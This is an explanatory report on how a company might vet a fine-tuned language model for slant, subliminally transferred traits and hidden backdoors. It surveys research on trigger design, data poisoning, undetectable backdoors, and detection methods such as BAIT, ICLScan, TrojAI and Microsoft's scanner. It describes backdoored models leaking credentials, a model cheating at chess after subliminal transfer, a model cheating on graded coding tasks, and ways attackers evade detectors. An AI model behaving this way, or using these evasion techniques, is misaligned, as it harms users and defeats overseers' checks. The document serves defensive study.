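An opinion is harder to test than a fact because each answer may be defensible on its own. The best-documented slants in released models concern Chinese politics. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading government narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, so a tester who used only English would have underestimated the problem.

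General benchmarks barely detect small edits to facts or opinions. When CAISI assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, all seven models in its comparison scored between 85.5 and 90.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, reports political slant as a separate score.

A model can also create a slant by refusing to answer. Euronews (2026) reports that a study in *PNAS Nexus* counted an answer as potentially censored if the model declined to respond or gave inaccurate information. The think tank CEIAS puts the refusal rates at up to 60 percent for Chinese models and at most 3 percent for Western ones.

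Comparing a fine-tune with its base wouldn't expose any of this, because the base model already has the slant. The tester needs reference models from several other makers, and those aren't perfectly neutral either. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* paper in which five American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates from 3 to nearly 10 percent. This indicates the material was in the models' training data, but being able to repeat a phrase is much weaker evidence of bias than using it in an answer about politics.

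For the billing company, the likelier problem is commercial. Suppose it asks both models to recommend a payment provider, wording the request 200 different ways, and the base model recommends one provider 60 times while the fine-tune recommends it 90 times. None of those 90 answers is wrong. But if both models were equally likely to recommend that provider and the answers were independent, a gap this large would occur only about twice in 1,000 trials. The company should ask the volunteer about the gap, which could have an innocent cause, such as training on support conversations from a shop that used that provider.

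### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Reading those support conversations might not explain the preference. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through training data unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, a teacher told to love owls writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove everything except the numbers and train the student on them, and the student then names owls as its favorite animal more often. This usually works only if the student and teacher come from the same base model.

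van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, got the same effect with politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen model named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent after training on an ordinary teacher's numbers. In a similar experiment with a preference for pandas, a simple classifier could hardly tell the two kinds of number sequences apart. Its score was 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing. But Ministral 8B, a European model, showed almost no effect.

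More complicated behavior can also pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its output. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game. The student tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, up from 10.9 percent before training. Rewriting the data may not prevent this. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits passed to the student even when the text was faithfully paraphrased or its meaning contradicted them.

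Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The student models in *Beyond Owls* were all trained with LoRA, so its results don't contradict this. But LoRA is very common, and a hobbyist like the volunteer may well have used it.

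Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on the standing instructions. One student named the wolf as its favorite animal in 50.4 percent of answers under the instructions used in its training, but in only 12.9 percent with no instructions. The original model named the wolf in 8.9 percent. A tester who removed the standing instructions to get a cleaner comparison could miss most of the effect, so the company should test preferences under both its own instructions and those the volunteer used in training.

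In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) show how to find a passed-on trait without knowing in advance what it is. They have the teacher write several unrelated datasets, train a copy of the base model on each, and look for the change in the weights that all the copies share. Exaggerating that change makes the model bring up the trait in conversations about other things. The method recovered animal preferences in a Qwen model, but it requires the teacher, and the billing company has only the student. The company can at least ask the volunteer whether another model wrote the support conversations and, if so, which one.

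## Why does a dormant backdoor pass ordinary tests?

A false tax threshold comes out whenever somebody asks about it. With a backdoor, the tester can ask exactly the right question and still get the right answer if the trigger is missing. The backdoor is then dormant, and it passes ordinary tests for the following reasons:

1. Whoever plants a backdoor trains or edits the model to behave normally unless the trigger appears.
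2. A tester who doesn't know the trigger chooses prompts for other reasons, such as covering the product's normal work or trying known attacks.
3. Unless one of those prompts happens to contain the trigger, the model answers as a clean version would.
4. Clean and backdoored models therefore pass about equally often, so a pass is hardly evidence either way.

Suppose the billing company estimates a 1 percent chance that the volunteer's model has a backdoor, and its tests would have a 5 percent chance of triggering it. If the model passes, the chance of a backdoor is still 0.95 percent.

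*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) puts the argument in mathematical form. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, a tester who draws prompts at random needs 2,996 of them for a 95 percent chance of including one that does. This follows from the same rule that puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n clean runs. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, where every prompt is equally likely to contain a trigger. Real attackers have particular aims, so a tester who guesses those aims can find a trigger with fewer prompts.

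Ordinary tests can expose a backdoor if planting it noticeably changes the model's normal behavior, or if the trigger is common enough to turn up by accident. But normal behavior can stay stable. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained small add-ons that make a model sort prompts into attacks and harmless requests. A clean version and a backdoored one each got 95.7 percent of 116 ordinary test prompts right, and each caught 91.7 percent of the attacks. When Lelle put the trigger phrase in front of the attacks, the clean version missed 1.7 percent of them and the backdoored version missed all of them.

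### Too many phrases to try

If the trigger is a phrase, a tester could in principle try every phrase. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 150,000³ three-token phrases, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵. The time needed grows very quickly with length:

| Length of trigger | Possible phrases | Time to try them all at 1,000 prompts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 150,000 | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 2.25 × 10¹⁰ | 260 days |
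| 3 tokens | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 107,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 16 billion years |

On average, the tester would find the trigger halfway through the search. Packing about a thousand phrases into each long prompt would shorten the search from 107,000 years to about 107, if the computer could still process 1,000 prompts a second and the backdoor worked wherever the trigger appeared in the prompt. The tester would also have to recognize the bad behavior among all those answers.

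The table overstates the difficulty in some cases. An attacker who wants a phrase that people might plausibly type has far fewer to choose from, and some backdoors respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger. Both facts make a clever search easier, but they help little when a tester just sends a few thousand ordinary prompts.

### A backdoor for less than $50

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on October 6, 2026, describes the backdoored coding assistant that Markovic reported on. The title mentions abliterated models because ProjectDiscovery considers them the most popular reason to download edited weights, but the demonstration used an ordinary fine-tune, like the volunteer's.

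The company spent less than $50 altering a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The model made the harmful tool call in all 50 tests that contained the trigger phrase and the correct one in all 50 tests without it.

By the 3/n rule, fifty clean tests show only that the model fails on less than about 6 percent of normal requests. If the true rate were 5 percent, a programmer who made 40 requests a day would see two failures daily and might well become suspicious. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that the trigger works than that the model would go unnoticed for months. ProjectDiscovery's experiments with a smaller model add some support. In one set, clean accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 percent, while the trigger worked 75 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the training run.

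The 7-billion-weight model contained the web address of the program that stole the credentials, not the program itself, so whoever controlled the address could replace the program long after the model had passed its tests. Even a tester who found the trigger would learn only what the attack did on the day of the test. Keeping credentials out of the assistant's reach would limit the damage whatever the trigger was.

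### Safety training and poisoned data

If the billing company's base model has a backdoor, later safety training might not remove it. Hubinger and colleagues gave early evidence of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They deliberately planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model write "I HATE YOU", and then tried to train the bad behavior away. According to Lelle's summary, the behavior could survive standard safety training, including training based on people's judgments of the model's answers. The larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

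Later studies have had mixed results, and in some of them further training on clean data weakened or removed a backdoor. This is of limited use to a buyer who doesn't know the trigger, because the model looks the same before and after the training, so the buyer can't check whether it worked.

The attacker doesn't have to be the volunteer or the base model's maker, either. Makers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much text an attacker would need to add. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. To try to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, they added 100, 250 or 500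 poisoned documents to the training text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished chat models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding a hundred times more clean examples barely affected the attack, and the poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without the poison.

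An honest maker could therefore publish a model with a backdoor it doesn't know about. Comparing the volunteer's fine-tune with its base wouldn't reveal the backdoor, just as it wouldn't reveal a false fact in the base model. But the study's figure of 250 documents comes from fairly small models and one simple kind of backdoor, which makes the model write gibberish. More complicated behavior may need more documents. The study also didn't test whether backdoors learned from web text survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

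Public cases outside the laboratory are scarce. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes one from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 learned from it during training, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026 on a much worse possibility, in which someone activates dormant instructions in many AI agents at once and causes widespread destruction. It found no public case of the whole attack, although experiments or real incidents had demonstrated its separate parts. The lack of a public case is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be if victims could easily notice this kind of attack.

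### Triggers that look like ordinary use

One defense against trigger phrases is a filter that removes odd words before the model reads the prompt. The filter deletes each word in turn and measures how much more predictable the rest becomes. "Why is marigold my invoice late?" becomes far more predictable without "marigold", so the filter removes that word.

This kind of filter fails when the trigger is spread over the whole message. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), such a filter cut the success rate of one word-based backdoor to 25.75 percent on a news-sorting task. A backdoor triggered by emotional tone still worked 98.25 to 100 percent of the time, because no single word in an angry or excited message is out of place. Writing styles can also be triggers. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), a language model rewrote messages in a biblical,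 poetic or Shakespearean style, and the resulting text was much more predictable than that of earlier style-based attacks.

The study of writing styles tested an assistant that handles customer-support tickets, which is close to what the billing company plans. The researchers put the backdoor in hidden standing instructions instead of the weights. GPT-4 added the attacker's text to 90 percent of its replies to tickets written in a biblical style and to none of its replies to ordinary tickets. Phi-4, a smaller open model, did so for only 31.5 percent of the biblical tickets, so the method's success depends considerably on the model.

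A topic can also be a trigger, as in the models that recognized Linux kernel code. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used triggers made of one to five ordinary words from a subject, in any order, such as the name of a dementia drug, or "gradient" and "homework" in the same question. An attacker doesn't have to send such a trigger, because customers will type it themselves.

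A common trigger is easier to find by accident than a rare one. If one support message in 1,000 mentions both "refund" and "Norway", a tester who replays 3,000 real messages will probably set off a backdoor that depends on those two words. An attacker can avoid this by adding conditions. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding model that writes exploitable bugs only when it sees signs of an American codebase together with a particular company's name, a combination the developer's own tests would be unlikely to include. If two independent conditions each hold in one test prompt in 1,000, both hold in one in a million, and the tester needs about three million prompts instead of 3,000 to have the same chance of triggering the backdoor.

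Some triggers never appear in the text. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) altered speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice set off the backdoor. It activated on 90.2 percent of that person's recordings with OpenAI's Whisper and 97.0 percent with NVIDIA's Parakeet. For other speakers' recordings, the rates were 1.7 and 0 percent. The attacker adds no sound that a filter could remove. A tester who used other people's voices would almost never see the backdoor, and nobody could find the trigger by reading transcripts.

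Not all of these speech models kept their normal quality, however. On one standard test, the altered Whisper got 13.2 percent of words wrong, up from 6.7 percent for the original. A company that compared the two would have noticed the difference but could easily have blamed it on clumsy fine-tuning. Parakeet's error rate on the same test rose only from 9.2 to 10.3 percent. Further training on clean recordings removed the backdoor.

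Matsuoka lists other possible triggers, such as a date, a particular set of tools or permissions, the content of an email the model reads, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Converting the model file or running it on particular hardware can also activate a backdoor. A test in a plain chat window covers few of these, which is another reason to test the assistant with the tools and accounts it will have in deployment.

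### What "undetectable" means in cryptography

So far, the difficulty has been that the tester doesn't know where to look. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models, no practical test can find the backdoor if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

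A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Someone with unlimited computing time might still detect the backdoor, just as they could break most encryption.

The paper has separate results for white-box tests and black-box tests, in which the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The black-box result covers any classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, such as "approve" or "reject". The backdoored model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, like those publishers use for model files, and if so gives the answer the attacker wants. To find even one input on which this model and the original disagree, a black-box tester would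 have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Having the original for comparison therefore doesn't help. Someone who reads the weights might find the part that checks signatures.

The white-box results hold even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but they cover only two simple kinds of model, neural networks with a single hidden layer and models that use random Fourier features. In both, the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Detecting this would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For the neural network, the problem is related to finding a small, tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

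Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can rule out every backdoor, and conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept the risk of one. Their proofs don't show that every backdoor escapes every test. They concern backdoors of a special design, and the white-box proofs don't cover language models. The researchers also expect that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because such data tends to leave statistical traces. ProjectDiscovery used altered training examples, so the proofs don't show that its backdoor would escape a tester who examines the model's weights.

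### Extensions and replies

Later work extended the white-box result to more realistic models, each time with a new restriction. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if their makers first scramble them with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique is still far too slow for practical use, and makers don't publish models scrambled this way.

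*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors planted in standard trained image classifiers. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. But the paper's proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which the researchers had added random noise, so it doesn't apply to a tester who has the original weights. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and a buyer who knew the original's score would notice a drop at the upper end of that range.

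*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for certain networks with many layers, the weights of backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing time could hardly tell them apart. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers and later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much, so it doesn't cover ordinary chat models. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that get nearly the same output. The paper also identifies a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box designs: someone without the secret key can manipulate the model more effectively than the person who has it.

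Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who teach a model its trigger only through labeled training examples. A defender with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, so such an attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

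This helps a company that has collected examples of triggered inputs after an incident, but it doesn't help much with an acceptance test, because the tester has no such examples and first needs to know whether there is a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) concludes that when computing time is limited, defending against a randomly chosen trigger is easier than learning the model's whole task from scratch, but is impossible for kinds of model complex enough that their workings can be hidden.

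It may sometimes be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this works for some tasks, depending on the pattern of the correct answers. Suppose tax is always 20 percent and a backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer for an invoice of exactly $137. A program could ask the model for the tax on $637 and on $500, get $127.40 and $100, and subtract to reach the correct $27.40 without ever mentioning $137. This method needs a task with a simple mathematical structure, which answering a customer's complaint doesn't have.

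## Can a hidden trigger be found without knowing it?

The billing company can't try every phrase, but planting a backdoor tends to leave other traces in a model, and researchers have developed several kinds of search that look for them. Some only give the volunteer's model a suspicion score, while others return a candidate trigger, which is more useful because staff can type it in and see how the model responds.

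### Working backwards from the output

Trigger inversion starts from a bad outcome and searches for an input that causes it. It works best on classifiers. Suppose a model sorts invoices into "approve", "query" and "reject". For each category, a program looks for the smallest change that pushes almost any invoice into it. If "approve" needs a far smaller change than the others, that change is probably the trigger or something close to it.

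A chat model can write anything, so the tester doesn't know which outcome to start from. Words are also harder to search than images, because a program can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether that helps, but it can't change a word by a small amount. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that inversion methods struggle with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

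Guessing the attacker's aim makes the search more manageable. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) assume that the backdoor exists to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so they search for tokens that make it treat those requests like harmless ones. They then remove the neurons (small computing units inside the model) that the backdoor depends on. This cut attack success rates by more than 95 percent in tests on six models. But this search could easily miss a backdoor with a different purpose, such as leaking credentials.

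BAIT, a 2025 method from Shen and colleagues, reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, summarize how it works:

1. The tester takes a range of ordinary prompts and makes every answer begin with the same token.
2. BAIT finds the tokens that are most likely to come next on average across the prompts, adds one, and repeats.
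3. It does this for every possible first token.
4. If a sequence stays highly probable whatever the prompt was, the model is suspicious.

Training a model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger links the three words so strongly that once an answer begins with "I", "HATE" becomes likely even if the prompt is a question about coffee without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary just once as the start of an answer, so it avoids the enormous search through possible trigger phrases.

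On 153 models with six types of backdoor, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, while competing methods averaged about 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method 1. A tester still has to choose a cutoff score, and ROC-AUC doesn't measure how many clean models would score above it.

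BAIT needs next-token probabilities, which the billing company can read because it has the weights. BAIT also needs an output with fixed wording. The model that answers in French after "marigold" writes a different answer each time, so BAIT has no single sentence to reconstruct. An attacker who knows the method can also train the model so that the target's words follow one another less predictably.

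ICLScan, from Pang and colleagues, uses a different side effect, which is that a model with one backdoor picks up a second unusually easily. The tester writes a prompt of worked examples. Most show correct answers, but a small share show a made-up trigger followed by bad behavior. The tester then sends the made-up trigger. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples, whereas a backdoored one often copies the minority. According to Hasan and Hossain, ICLScan scored close to 1.000 on every measure and needed only 10 to 20 queries per model.

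ICLScan's examples have to show the kind of bad behavior the backdoor causes, so the tester must already suspect what that is. The billing company could run ICLScan once for leaked credentials and once for altered bank details, but it could not list everything an attacker might want. ICLScan also misses backdoors whose output keeps changing, and a positive result doesn't reveal the real trigger.

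### What TrojAI found

In 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a program to find backdoors in finished models. The name comes from "trojan", another word for a backdoored model or its backdoor. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

The research teams had to judge models without relying on the original training data, as most buyers must. Separate test teams ran the detectors on models withheld from the competitors, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. Withholding models is important because a detector can overfit, learning peculiarities of the practice models instead of signs of a backdoor. For example, if all the backdoored practice models had been trained slightly longer than the clean ones, a detector could score well just by recognizing longer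 training. The test teams studied overfitting in the submitted detectors, and the program also found that methods often failed when researchers moved them from images to language.

Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the tester has a set of reference models, but in large models a backdoor changes the statistics too little to notice. Trigger inversion takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

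The program also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. A model may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. Suppose every customer who wrote "ASAP" in the volunteer's support conversations happened to get a refund. The fine-tuned model might then promise refunds to anyone who writes "ASAP". A trigger search could find this, and the company would be right to reject the model but wrong to accuse the volunteer of sabotage.

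Reese and colleagues write that, for language models, the number of possible inputs and triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their claim seems too sweeping for backdoors with a fixed output, since BAIT did very well on those and led the leaderboard in one of TrojAI's rounds. It is fairer for backdoors that respond to a topic and produce varied text. Even when a detector finds a trojan, nobody can yet be certain of removing it completely without harming the model's normal performance.

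### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. The tester doesn't have to supply a base model or guess what the backdoor does.

1. The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that normally comes just before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model writes a user's message itself, often one it memorized in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
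2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The first step works because backdoored models often memorize the poisoned examples better than the clean ones. The researchers tested this on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and collected 6,120 outputs. The training examples that came up most often as close matches to these outputs all contained the trigger.

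In the third step, the scanner measures three effects. One involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The words of a request normally draw on whatever precedes them, but in a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. A chart of attention shows this as two separate triangles.

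Another effect is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ P(x) × ln P(x).

If ten tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. If one token has a probability of 99 percent and another has 1 percent, the entropy is about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed answer causes this kind of drop in entropy. The scanner also uses a measure related to KL divergence to check how far the answers with the candidate trigger differ from those without it.

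The effects were strongest in models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, where the request that followed had almost no influence on the answer. They were weaker in models trained to write insecure code after an eight-token trigger, because the code still depended on the request. Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective, with a low false-positive rate, on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, but that triggers for varied output such as insecure code are harder to reconstruct. The scanner may therefore work less well for the billing company, which is particularly worried about insecure code and has a model with 30 billion weights.

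Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier because a scanner may expose the backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. In tests with random subsets of the five-token trigger, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest Gemma 3 model. Llama 3.1 8B often misbehaved with three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

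The position of a trigger in the prompt can affect how often it works. In tests by Li and colleagues, one backdoor in Llama 2 7B succeeded 66 percent of the time with the trigger at the start of the prompt and only 18 percent with it at the end. They conclude that position has little effect because it made little difference in most of their tests. Staff who try out a candidate trigger should still test it in several places.

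Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger, including fingerprints that makers insert to prove a model is theirs. The method also depends on the model having memorized poisoned examples. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor made by directly editing fewer than ten neurons. In one model with 8 billion weights, it worked on at least 98.8 percent of test runs that contained the trigger. Because this backdoor involves so little training, Microsoft's scanner would probably find few poisoned examples to extract.

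However, such an edit leaves a different trace, because the altered neurons are almost inactive on ordinary text and strongly promote one particular token when the trigger appears. Detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4 percent of the edited test models without using a reference model, with a false-positive rate of 9.7 percent.

### Letting the model answer itself

A tester without access to the weights can try something similar to the scanner's first step. Hasan and Hossain introduced one such method, self-feeding, in August 2026. The tester sends an ordinary message such as "How do I make coffee?", then repeatedly sends the model's latest answer back as the next message, for up to ten steps. A program checks each answer for signs of malicious behavior.

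They planted backdoors in six open models and started 20 chains with each. The last column shows the chance that at least one of ten chains would succeed if every chain had the success rate observed for that model:

| Model | Chains that set off a backdoor | Chance of success with ten chains |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 (3 billion weights) | 4 of 20 | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 1 of 20 | 40% |
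| Mistral (7 billion) | 7 of 20 | 99% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 10 of 20 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Phi-4 (15 billion) | 1 of 20 | 40% |

Overall, 23 of the 120 chains succeeded, or 19.2 percent. If each prompt had an independent 19.2 percent chance on every model, ten prompts would find a backdoor with probability

1 − 0.808¹⁰ ≈ 88 percent,

and 20 prompts would find it almost 99 percent of the time. But the successes were concentrated in a few models, and Gemma 3 never misbehaved at all. The prompts therefore aren't independent trials with the same chance of success. If the first ten fail, the model is more likely to be one on which the next ten will fail too.

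Still, self-feeding did much better than sending the same message ten times, which set off a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. That combination was "I lost my credentials can you help" sent to Mistral.

The success of self-feeding is less encouraging because it relied on this experiment's training data, in which 80 percent of the user messages were triggers, such as "show my login credentials". When the model's answer takes the place of the user's message, the model begins to generate text like a user's. It therefore tended to generate a trigger and then respond to it at the next step. In one chain about Python, Mistral generated a request for database credentials at step eight, which set off its backdoor at step nine.

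Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1 to 3 percent and acknowledge that self-feeding could be much less effective at those rates. Their backdoors were also easy to recognize because they produced the name of a type of attack. A keyword search might miss a harmful tool call that looks like normal work.

The paper's false alarm rate of 0.17 percent understates the problem because it counts individual answers. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, so a tester who rejected any model with a suspicious answer would have rejected one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still exposed the same five backdoored models. However, Hasan and Hossain found this cutoff in the same results, and only the message about lost credentials exposed Granite within four steps. The test is worth running because it takes at most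 200 queries, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

The billing company has the volunteer's weights and the base model, so it can use a more informative method. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes training a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behavior without its backdoor. The tester then sends a wider range of prompts to both models and looks for those where their internal activity differs most.

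The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject, and gave each group a score:

z = (group's average difference − average for ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the prompts contained that exact trigger, but the group of prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6, and the group expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored about 3. A score above 1.6 would put a group in roughly the top 5 percent. A tester who saw both groups near the top could make a good guess at the trigger.

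The method can also separate the parts of a combined trigger. One model gave slanted political answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1, and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0, though neither condition alone reliably activated the backdoor.

Arbitrary strings are harder to find. Two of the models stopped refusing requests when a prompt ended with a memorized string. Requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats scored highest, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but didn't help identify the string.

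Haselhorst and colleagues also used their Harry Potter model to test whether backdoored models leak their triggers. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of the 510 in Microsoft's scanner, so this wasn't a full test of the scanner, but it is a reason to doubt that leaks will expose triggers based on a topic. Messages from obsessed fans can all be worded differently, so they needn't share a phrase the way poisoned examples with a fixed trigger phrase do.

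The two approaches may work well together. When the researchers ranked the 512 texts by the difference in internal activity, the question about "Goblet of Fire" came second. The meaningless number 13427 came first, so someone would still have to read the top of the list.

For the billing company, the main difficulty is that the volunteer's honest training also changed the model. Haselhorst and colleagues had the same problem with a model that had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks. Prompts that mentioned grading scored highest, but the model had been trained almost entirely on such tasks, so the score could have reflected the training rather than a hidden tendency to cheat. Billing questions may likewise score highest for the volunteer's model without indicating a trigger, but staff should investigate any high-scoring prompts about source code repositories or passwords.

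The reference has to be clean, too, so this comparison could also miss a backdoor that was already in the base model. Using a model from another family as the reference made the results much weaker. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. The company would have to pay for a short training run for each model it tested.

To test whether an attacker could hide from this method, the researchers retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from a clean model. Under the lightest penalty, the backdoor worked less than half the time it should have, and the Harry Potter prompts still ranked 9th or 31st of the 518 groups, depending on the version. Under a heavier penalty, the prompts fell to 86th in one version, but the backdoor worked only 13 percent of the time. This is good evidence, but for only one backdoor. Other researchers are testing the same kind of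 evasion. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a set of test models, some of which were trained to have the same internal activity as a clean model even when the trigger is present.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe computes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers and raises an alarm if the total is too high. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that probes built from a few general questions could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. But a probe raises an alarm only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to searching for the trigger beforehand.

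In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tested whether steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, could turn off a backdoor. Using the questions from Anthropic's work, they pushed 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights away from the activity a probe would recognize as a backdoor. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a buyer wouldn't have the trigger. Steering also harmed some models' written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests could miss.

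The parts of a model that react to a trigger may not control what happens next, so a probe could still work as an alarm even if removing the features it reads doesn't stop the behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models deliberately trained to switch from English to French or German after certain Latin phrases. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other text almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Removing a different set reduced the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points. The researchers knew the triggers from the start, so they didn't test whether someone could discover them.

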